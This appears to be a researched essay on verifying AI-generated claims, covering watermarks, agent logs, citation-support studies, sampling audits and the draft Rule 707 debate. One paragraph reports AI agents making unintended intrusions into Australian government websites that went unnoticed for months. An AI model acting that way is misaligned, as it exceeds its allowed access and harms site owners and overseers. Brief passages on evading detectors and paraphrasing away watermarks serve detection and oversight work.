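The manifest is attached to the file, so anyone who copies a sentence out of the PDF normally leaves it behind. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva point out that a screen capture also breaks the link. A manifest can be hidden in plain text as invisible characters, which may survive copying and pasting but disappear if someone retypes the sentence or a program strips unusual characters. A missing manifest is therefore no evidence that a text is fake. A valid one is much stronger evidence of where a text came from, although a forger might steal a signing key. The benchmark in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* covers 12,000 images, audio clips and videos but no text, so it can't show how often marks on text survive ordinary use.

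C2PA secures a record, while PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for writing one. PROV has three main categories: entities, activities and agents. In the ferry example, the article and the sentence are entities, the search and the edit are activities, and the consultant is an agent. Standard terms link them, so one program can read another's record and work out that the sentence derives from the article. But PROV does not verify anything by itself, so a valid PROV record could describe a search that never happened.

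Watermarks are harder to lose because they are in the choice of words. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list" at each step, and makes the model more likely to choose words on it. Someone with the key can later count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text of *n* words contains *n*/2 green words on average, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. An ordinary 25-word sentence would have at least 18 green words about 2% of the time. For 200 words of ordinary text, the chance of reaching the same proportion, 144 green words, is below one in a billion. So a watermark that works well for a long answer can be too weak for a single sentence. Paraphrasing weakens it further by replacing the words.

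The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common watermarked text is. Suppose a detector finds 99% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 out of 10,000 texts have a watermark, the detector flags 99 of them and also 99 of the remaining 9,900, so half of its positive results are wrong. If half of the texts have a watermark, only 1% of its positive results are wrong. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, reports that detectors that look for an AI style instead of a watermark have high rates of false alarms for people writing in English as a second language, and that swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets can defeat these detectors.

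Some watermarks also encode the time when the model wrote the text. Che and colleagues object that accuracy falls as designers add more information, and that the provider can create a watermark with a false earlier date. They propose secret keys that change over time and that nobody can return to an earlier state, kept in secure hardware that a regulator supervises. In theory, this would recover the exact time and stop the provider from backdating, which could help in a copyright dispute. For the ferry claim, however, even a perfect watermark would establish only that an AI system wrote the sentence on February 9, not what the news article said.

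An agent log is more useful for that. It lists the searches an AI system ran, the pages it fetched, the tools it used, and the text it produced. It can show that the passage with the 14 was in the model's input before it wrote the sentence, but not that the model relied on it. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) looked for such traces from Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, which run language models on a person's own computer. He installed them on clean Windows and Linux test machines and recovered plain-text prompt histories and detailed records of which models had run. Users can show how they got an answer with these files, but anyone can edit a plain text file, so the files are less convincing without a hash that someone else recorded at the time.

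If the system retrieved nothing, the remaining place to look is its training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds word-for-word matches between an answer from one of the institute's models and the text that trained it. This works because the institute publishes its training data, which most commercial developers don't. A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that document, but the same phrase may appear in thousands of others. If the model paraphrased its source, there may be no match. Other methods estimate how the answer would change if the developer had left a document out of training. That is closer to what the reader wants to know, but the estimates are rough and require a lot of computation for large models.

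### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude, working for 21 hours, had found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes an enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template, a partner gene, and a long array of repeats that resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic said Claude had found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists."

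Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team already knew about the finding. He told *The New York Times*, in an account republished in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched its work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) adds that the team had studied the enzymes for four years, nicknamed them "jumbotrons," and known of the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used the information to train later models.

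He later told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding," according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and acknowledged that he could not prove it. He thought it more likely that the search had involved much more human direction and earlier scientific knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies.

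Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team can't read them. It also said it knew of no published work describing the system, which is compatible with Mestre's account because his work was unpublished. Both sides could be largely right if the Copenhagen team noticed the repeats first and Claude found them independently.

Dated drafts would show who noticed the repeats first. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation in a private Claude account, so Anthropic's servers should have a record of when he uploaded them, unless someone has deleted it. The record would be unusually convincing because Mestre could not have altered it and Anthropic has no reason to backdate it in his favor. It would not settle who deserves credit, since scientists often credit whoever publishes first.

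To find out whether Mestre's work reached Claude through training, an independent examiner would need the training data of the model that ran the search, and the date when Anthropic stopped adding to it. Anything he uploaded after that date could not have influenced the model. The examiner could search the rest for distinctive sentences from his drafts, or for "jumbotron" near "reverse transcriptase," the type of enzyme. A match with a private draft would contradict Anthropic's statement, unless the text had also reached the model from somewhere else. Finding no match would support the statement if the examiner could confirm that the data was complete. An access log would show whether anyone on the biology team had opened Mestre's conversations.

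An examiner can use the agent logs to check how much humans directed the work. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that session transcripts show Claude looking directly at the DNA sequences and recognizing the strange repeats. Bot Mutiny points out that the report describes a first phase that ran "without human intervention" and a second in which the human authors directed the analysis. The transcripts could confirm where one phase ended and the other began. But an examiner would also need the initial prompt, any background files the agents received, and the logs of earlier runs. If Anthropic had tried the search several times and added hints after each failure, the final run might look entirely autonomous from its transcripts.

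Even a complete transcript may not be enough to trace a claim to its source. One agent called the DNA beside the enzyme's gene "spectacular" because it could see the repeats "by eye." The remark is good evidence of what the agent was examining at that moment, but it can't rule out that something in training had made the model more likely to notice such a pattern. Checking that would require the training data, which Anthropic holds.

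### Storage, privacy and control

Storing these records costs little. If a saved web page takes up two megabytes, the pages behind 1,000 claims fit into two gigabytes. Reading the records costs much more. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its AI agents, including intrusions into Australian government websites, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. One intrusion, into a New South Wales site, took place in June, but OpenAI did not discover it until September 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). The log had probably existed since June, but nobody had looked at the relevant part. A short record attached to each claim avoids much of this searching, because the checker knows which entry to open.

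Privacy is a better reason to keep less. Murtuza warns that chat logs can contain medical, financial and other confidential information that people typed believing nobody else would read it. The fear of exposure can drive users away even if the provider has done nothing wrong. Mestre said he was giving up Claude despite Anthropic's denial, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). For most claims, a checker needs only the query, the passage and the edits. The consultant can give those to the council and keep the rest private or delete it after a fixed period, but he should not delete anything once somebody has disputed the claim.

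Logs that belong to the party under scrutiny are a harder problem. As Dookhan showed, a person who can write in the logbook can make it look complete. One remedy is to include each entry's hash in the next entry and send the latest hash to an outsider every day. Anyone who later changes or removes an entry then has to change every hash after it, and the new hashes will not match the ones the outsider holds. Companies that don't want to publish their logs could let a trusted examiner inspect them in private, as *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* suggests for testing forensic software. Neither remedy works for something the company never logged. An examiner might notice a missing hour or a result with no search behind it, but a run omitted entirely may leave nothing to find.

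## Check that the source supports the claim

Even if the council has a genuine repair log and a complete record of how the consultant's AI system turned a news article into a sentence, someone still has to read the article and the log and decide whether they support the sentence. Courts treat this mostly as a question of weight. It takes longer than the earlier checks because it can't be done with a search or a hash.

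### What counts as support

A useful test is to put "according to the source" in front of the claim and ask whether a sensible reader would agree. Suppose the claim is "The island ferry broke down 14 times in 2025, mostly because of dirty fuel." A source gives *full* support if it lists 14 breakdowns that year and gives dirty fuel as the cause of most of them. Support is *partial* if the source lists the breakdowns but not their causes, and *absent* if the source is an article about ferry fares. The source *contradicts* the claim if it lists 11 breakdowns.

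A claim that the source contradicts calls for a different response from one that the source doesn't mention. If the source contradicts the claim, at least one of them is wrong. If the source doesn't mention the point, the claim may still be true, and another source may support it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found both problems in Google's AI Overviews (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). One Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its sources, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another named a website selling tickets to the Coachella music festival, but none of its sources mentioned the website.

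Even a source that fully supports a claim may not be enough for the reader's purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. A short news item may fully support the figure of 14 and still be a poor basis for ending the ferry company's contract.

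### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually score citations with two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claim. Suppose an AI system's report on the ferry has 40 claims and 50 citations. If the citations fully support 30 of the claims, recall is 30/40, or 75%. If 40 of the citations support the claim beside them, precision is 40/50, or 80%.

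A system can easily inflate either measure alone. It could raise its recall by citing dozens of pages for every claim, since one of them might support it. It could raise its precision by citing sources only for the easiest claims, because an uncited claim lowers recall but doesn't affect precision.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined these measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* and covered cases where a sentence's support is split between sources. Suppose a sentence states that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count as good.

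"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" reports a test of four AI search engines in early 2023, in which 34 hired graders checked answers to 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences that needed support (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. The engines with less precise citations tended to be rated more helpful, though four engines are too few to establish a pattern. The systems tested are now out of date, so the scores are mainly useful as a baseline for later tests.

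Neither measure shows how many whole answers a reader can rely on. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers contained something that their sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers had some part that lacked support. If the unsupported statements had been scattered at random, an answer with five statements would have had only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of containing none. Over half of the answers actually contained none, so the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in certain answers, unless most answers were very short.

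### Tests of news and research tools

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The full report by the EBU and the BBC found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Some of these answers credited a broadcaster with a false claim it had never made.

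Much of the 31% figure comes from Gemini, which had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers. The other three assistants were each below 25%, and averaged about 17% if all four answered the same number of questions. The assistants had also improved. According to ASIS International, a security industry association, 51% of answers had significant problems in an earlier BBC study, compared with 37% in the newer one. The 37% seems to cover only the BBC's part of the newer study, since the figure for all broadcasters was 45%.

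Results for research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, vary widely. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran 303 questions through nine search and research tools in August 2025. In GPT-5's research mode, 12.5% of relevant statements had no support in any source the tool listed, compared with 97.5% in Perplexity's. The 97.5% figure is hard to reconcile with another result, that 58% of Perplexity's citations supported their statements, unless most of the good citations were on statements that the grading software had set aside as irrelevant.

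Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models and separated three questions that a reader might run together: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the claim. Here are five of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
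| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the headline would conclude that nearly all of these citations were good. As the limit on the agents' searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which fact came from which page.

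The scoring rule may be part of the problem. If several sentences have no citation and the next one does, the software applies that citation to all of them. Writers often intend this when they put a citation at the end of a paragraph, but not always, and longer reports may contain more places where the rule is wrong. Research agents have scored higher on other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

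### Two tests of the same product

Two 2026 studies of Google's AI Overviews show how much the method matters. In March and April, Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending searches, about half of them about sports, and got 7,583 Overviews. Software split the Overviews into 98,020 claims, compared each claim with the cited pages, and classed 11.0% as unsupported. The pages did not mention 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another over 1.4%.

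In September, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview's advice to keep the child awake did not appear on any of the pages it cited.

The fourfold difference probably comes from the studies' different questions and tests, not from Google's Overviews getting worse between April and September. The health questions were long and often complicated, whereas many trending searches have a simple factual answer. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the Overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for that claim, so a claim with a misplaced citation would pass the first test but fail the second. The second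 test is closer to what a reader does when clicking the link beside a sentence.

Agnoli and colleagues' figure also leaves out uncited factual statements, which made up a fifth of all the text. Citation recall would count these as failures. Adding them to the cited statements that the researchers could check lowers the supported share from 56.7% to about 40%.

### Support and truth

A claim can be false even when the cited source supports it, as when an Overview correctly cited an April Fool's story about bees. How often a system cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited a web page in 97.8% of its answers and was accurate in 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and was accurate in 93.7%.

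Agnoli and colleagues also compared support with medical quality. Software graded each Overview against a list of points that doctors had written for that question. Overviews whose statements had better support did not score higher, and those with no citations scored about the same as the rest. This doesn't show that checking support is pointless, because the grades apply to whole answers, and 89% of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost were for leaving something out. An answer can lose most of its points this way even if everything in it is true and has a good source. To find out whether supported claims are more often true, someone would have to grade the truth of each claim separately.

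Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. The cited pages may be out of date, Google's model may answer mostly from its training, or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it.

### Correct citations that the system did not use

A citation is faithful only if the system relied on the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the system to write it. In their example, a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?" may answer "Berlin" from its training and cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. The citation is correct but not faithful, and the reader would see the same text if the model had relied on the page.

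Wallat and colleagues looked for this behavior in Command R+, a model the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it a question and five Wikipedia passages and recorded which passages it cited for which phrases. They then took a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin," and added it to the end of a different passage, where it had no context and proved nothing. They asked the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered passage for that phrase.

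The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when it came from a document the model had judged relevant but had not cited before, and 55% when it came from a document the model had cited for something else. These percentages cover only cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer. Wallat and colleagues conclude that the model often finds support by matching words after it has settled on an answer.

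The 57% figure measures how often one kind of planted text misled the model, although the paper's summary can give the impression that it is the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The test also covers only one model, from 2024. Cohere's instructions had that model write its answer first without citations and then with them, which may encourage unfaithful citations. A planted phrase might also make a relevant passage actually more useful to the model.

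Other researchers have tried more direct methods. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) asks models to list the sources that influenced them and counts how often they leave out a source that influenced the answer or name one that did not. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses activation patching, which replaces some of the model's internal values during a run to see whether the citation changes. An ordinary reader can do a rough version of this test by removing the source and asking again. If the answer changes, the source probably influenced it, but if it stays the same, the model may have used its training or another page with the same fact.

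An unfaithful citation can still be useful, because a log that lists 14 breakdowns is good evidence for that figure whether or not the AI system used it. But if the company finds a missing page and corrects the log to 15, a system that relies on the log will write 15, while one that relies on its training may keep writing 14 and citing the log. Faithfulness also matters in a dispute over where an idea came from, such as the one over Anthropic's enzyme discovery, because a matching source found afterward is no evidence of how the system got the idea.

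### What citations do to readers

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have found problems, but they chose to check, so they may have been more suspicious to begin with.

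Most people don't check the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of real users and found that only 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on one of its sources. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had about eight sources each. If clicks were spread evenly among them, a bad citation would appear in about 800 visits, on average, before anyone opened it.

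People click on references more in experiments, perhaps because they know someone is watching. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users were the most active, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking about 12%. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

Looking at the references may not help readers spot bad ones. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that people who saw references spent more time on the first answer and clicked more, but it found no evidence that invalid references lowered their trust. This null result can't rule out a small effect. Still, a publisher should not assume that readers will report bad citations, so someone has to check them before publication.

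### Auditing a sample

Suppose the consultant's full report contains 400 claims with citations from an AI system. The council doesn't have time to check them all, but it can check a sample in four steps.

The first step is to split the text into claims. "The ferry broke down 14 times in 2025, twice as often as in 2024" contains two claims, and the source might support only one. This step can also miss claims, which then go unchecked. Xu and colleagues had people check how their software had split 100 Overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims it produced were faulty, but it had missed 273 facts.

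Next, the council numbers the claims and picks some at random. The first 60 would be easier to check, but they may come from a summary that the consultant wrote with more care. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) uses random sampling to find citation mistakes in research agents, which often consist of several smaller agents. It draws up to 10 sentences from each of these on each of 20 tasks, or roughly 200 per agent, and discards any that don't need a citation.

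Two people then judge each claim without seeing each other's verdicts or those of any software, because seeing a verdict first may sway them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares people who judged from scratch with people who started from a label supplied by GPT-4o.

Finally, the judges compare their verdicts and discuss the disagreements. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading. If two judges each mark 90% of claims as supported at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two judges who each marked 90% of claims as supported and agreed on 85% of claims would have a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Low agreement usually means the judges need a clearer rule, such as one on whether a two-minute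 stop counts as a breakdown.

If the council checks 60 randomly chosen claims and none fail, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of finding no failures would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. When no claims fail, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so bringing it down to 1% takes about 300 claims. If 3 of the 60 claims fail, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

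Even if all 60 sampled claims pass, the report could still contain nearly 20 bad ones. The calculation also assumes that the judges catch every failure in the sample. If they miss one in five, the limit rises from 5% to about 6%. If the council drops claims whose sources nobody can open, the result covers only the remaining claims, which may be better. The council should report the claims with inaccessible sources separately.

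A sample treats all claims as equally important, so the council should also check every claim its decision depends on. If the council might end the contract because of the 14 breakdowns, someone should look up that figure whether or not it is in the sample.

### Automated judges

Large tests depend on software to judge whether a source supports a claim. A person taking four minutes per claim would have needed more than 6,500 hours to check Xu and colleagues' 98,020 claims. The software is usually another language model, which receives the claim and the source and returns a label.

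Some of these judges agree well with people. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of doctors on medical sources more often than the doctors agreed with one another. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, the kappa between the software and an expert was about 0.82. The software in *GANDR* (2026) did worse. Two people with legal training labeled 148 claims without seeing its verdicts. It was good at flagging claims with weak support but poor at identifying what was wrong with them, and its exact label matched theirs only 45.8% of the time.

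Adding automated judges does not necessarily help. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three people graded legal reasoning about human rights cases. The models' quality ratings agreed with one another far more than the people's did, but they did not closely match the people's ratings. Three models may share a bias, so their agreement is not the same as agreement among three independent judges.

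If researchers know how often a judge errs in each direction, they can correct its total. Agnoli and colleagues labeled 100 statements by hand and found that 67 had support. Their software accepted 51 of those 67, or 76.1%, and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 33, or 9.1%. Let *p* be the true share of supported statements. The software should then accept 0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*) of all statements. It accepted 47.1% of the full set, and solving for *p* gives the 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues report. Because the correction rests on only 100 statements, the true figure could plausibly lie between 45% and 69%.

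A check this small can leave the error rate very uncertain. Xu and colleagues' software gave the same verdict as people on 98 of 100 claims, but it had marked only 20 of the 100 as clearly supported, and those 20 represent almost 83,000. One of the 20 verdicts was too generous, an error rate of 5%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from near zero to about 25%. Not all such errors would change the study's main result, since some of the claims may have had vaguer support rather than none.

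Correcting the total also doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. The council could run the software over all 400 claims and have a person read every claim it flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. Without that sample, the council would find the false alarms but not the unsupported claims the software missed.

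## Test the system that produced the claim

Some AI-generated claims go beyond their sources, so reading the sources can't settle whether the claims are true. Suppose the council asks an AI research assistant why the ferry kept stopping, and it answers, "Dirty fuel probably caused nine of the 14 breakdowns," citing the repair log and an article on marine engines. The log lists the stops and the article explains how dirty fuel blocks a filter, but the system inferred the number nine, which appears in neither. If a marine engineer had reached the same conclusion, the ferry company's lawyer could ask her how she reached it, but a machine's inference needs some other kind of test.

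### The test for a human expert

Under Rule 702, a qualified expert may give an opinion if the proponent shows the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the principles and methods behind it are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

Judges assess an expert's methods with questions from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which two families claimed that a morning-sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists in the field accept it. Lawyers call this test "*Daubert*" for short.

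Real data and a respectable method are not enough if the conclusion goes too far beyond them. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their opinions, saying that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. The ferry answer may also go too far beyond its data.

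### Draft Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so an expert who relies on an AI tool has to show that the tool is reliable, but it is not clear that anyone has to if the output is admitted without an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. In an abstract reproduced in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

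The federal drafting committee proposed to fill this gap with a new Rule 707. Furman recommended releasing it for public comment in May 2025, and the committee that oversees his committee approved the release on June 10, according to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025). Comments opened in August. The drafting committee held two hearings in January 2026 and had received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Members discussed a substantial rewrite on May 7.

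| | Published draft, 2025 | Rewrite, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony from a witness | The same, but only for "artificial intelligence" |
| Test | A reference to Rule 702's four conditions | The same conditions, written out |
| Does the proponent need an expert to show reliability? | The text did not require one | Ordinarily yes, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
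| Notice to the other side | Only in the accompanying note | In the rule itself |
| Exemption | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |

The rewrite uses the definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. The definition may still be too broad, since a thermostat makes decisions that influence a real environment. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's summary of an article is a prediction, a recommendation or neither.

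The committee did not publish the rewrite, because it wanted to hear from AI specialists and trial lawyers first. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the October 2026 symposium was to consider whether Rule 707 and the deepfake rule were necessary. The committee met in Boston on October 15, and Law360 describes the whole AI project as close to being shelved.

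Rule 707 therefore has no legal force, and the rewrite would need another round of public comment. Furman told the committee in May that even a rule published that summer could not take effect before December 2028. Rule 707 missed summer publication, so December 2029 is the earliest realistic date. This fits the estimate of more than three years in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). According to Bellin's abstract, the proposal did not survive public comment. That is true of the 2025 wording, but the committee was due to discuss the rewrite the day Solum posted the abstract.

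### Arguments over the draft

The two sides of criminal cases disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice told the committee that it had not yet appeared in court, and that judges could already require an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, answered that defenders were already seeing AI evidence offered without an expert. She was worried about programs that read the messages on a phone and infer relationships between people, which an expert would normally do, but not about programs that only copy the phone's contents. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since prosecutors often offer such evidence and defenders often have to answer it, but a few cases would be enough to prove Owens right.

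Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Other critics saw it as a way to introduce AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The rewritten rule largely meets this objection by ordinarily requiring an expert, but a party who can't afford one might lose the use of good AI evidence.

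Another dispute was whether a test for people suits machines. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues for using the same test because AI output often does the job of expert testimony and should not bypass its safeguards. Christina Cambo, an insurance defense lawyer from Florida, disagreed at the January 29 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). She argued that *Daubert* presumes a human expert who can explain the method, while even developers can't explain how a language model reached its answer. She wanted access to the data, the code, the validation studies and the version used. A comment in the committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) also urged it to write separate standards for machines.

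Daniel Capra, who drafts rules for the committee, objected that separate standards would subject the same AI output to two tests whenever an expert presented it. Under the draft note, judges should usually find a process unreliable if nobody can explain it. But an expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and producing validation studies that show a low error rate. This seems a sensible compromise for language models, because a good record on similar questions is better evidence than the model's own explanation, which may be fluent but wrong.

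Mark Abramowitz, a product liability lawyer, told the hearing that drug companies catalog complaints about their products and that some are considering having AI take the calls. If the software records chest pain as heartburn, the company's files will understate the warning it received. The director who passes on the printout can't explain the entry, and Abramowitz doubted that the draft rule would cover it, since the director would be testifying as an ordinary witness. An AI summary can distort a source in a similar way by replacing one word with another close to it in meaning.

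Bellin would abandon Rule 707 and expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. This would keep out the officer's testimony about ChatGPT unless an exception applied. But many exceptions depend on a person's reasons for being accurate, such as a patient's wish for the right treatment. For AI output, judges would probably have to turn to Rule 807, a catch-all exception for statements with "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness." They would then still have to ask how to test the system.

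### Questions for a research assistant

The draft note lists five matters for judges to consider, and the council could use the same list before relying on the claim about dirty fuel.

The first is whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represents the population in the case. For a research assistant, the retrieved documents matter at least as much. If most of them are about truck engines, or if the log gives a cause for only six of the 14 stops, the answer has a weak basis.

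The prompt is an input too. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules under which a court could require a party offering AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data and its prompts, and to give evidence that the system is reliable. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee responsible for the rules, points out that asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with that of her peers will produce a different result from asking it to compare her *lack* of productivity. Prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the rules would let the judge decide whether to order disclosure, but the judge may refuse to admit the output if a party keeps the prompts secret. The council should be at least as strict with a consultant who asked an AI system for evidence that the ferry is unreliable.

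The note's next consideration is whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions. A good score on legal questions is little evidence that an AI system can diagnose an engine. Results can differ greatly even for one product, as they did in the two tests of Google's AI Overviews, though they were also scored differently.

The council could run its own test by giving the assistant the records of 50 breakdowns on similar boats and hiding the causes, which mechanics have already confirmed. If the assistant gets five wrong, the best estimate of its error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. The council would also have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

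Judges should also look at which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question might produce "eight breakdowns" the next day. Even with a complete log, an auditor cannot rerun a model that the developer has withdrawn.

Another question is whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent can access it. Vendors have a reason to publicize only their good results, which may be why at least one kept its scores out of the Vals AI report.

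Last, the opponent should receive the kind of information a human expert must disclose. In federal civil cases, a hired expert normally must provide a report of her opinions and reasons, the facts she considered, her qualifications, and the cases she testified in over the previous four years. For the ferry answer, the equivalent would be the full prompt and answer, the retrieved pages, the model's exact version, and its results on similar questions.

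The claim about dirty fuel would probably fail, unless someone has shown that the assistant can diagnose a ferry's engine from its repair log. It could still be a useful lead, because the council could have a laboratory test the fuel, and that result would not depend on the assistant.

### Roth's substitutes for cross-examination

In *Machine Testimony*, Roth proposed a wider set of safeguards, some of which apply long before a trial. People who design and operate a machine can follow protocols that reduce errors, much as police follow procedures to avoid steering an eyewitness at a lineup. A protocol for an AI research assistant might require neutral prompts and a saved source passage for every claim.

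Roth also wants opponents to have access to the machine before trial to look for faults and try different inputs. This can expose errors that nobody could see in a printout. In *State v. Chun* (2008), outside experts examined a breath-alcohol machine's source code and found an error that could affect the result when a suspect gave a third breath sample. New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed the machine's use but ordered changes. A reader rarely has a chatbot's code but can still vary the inputs, for example by removing the article on dirty fuel and asking again.

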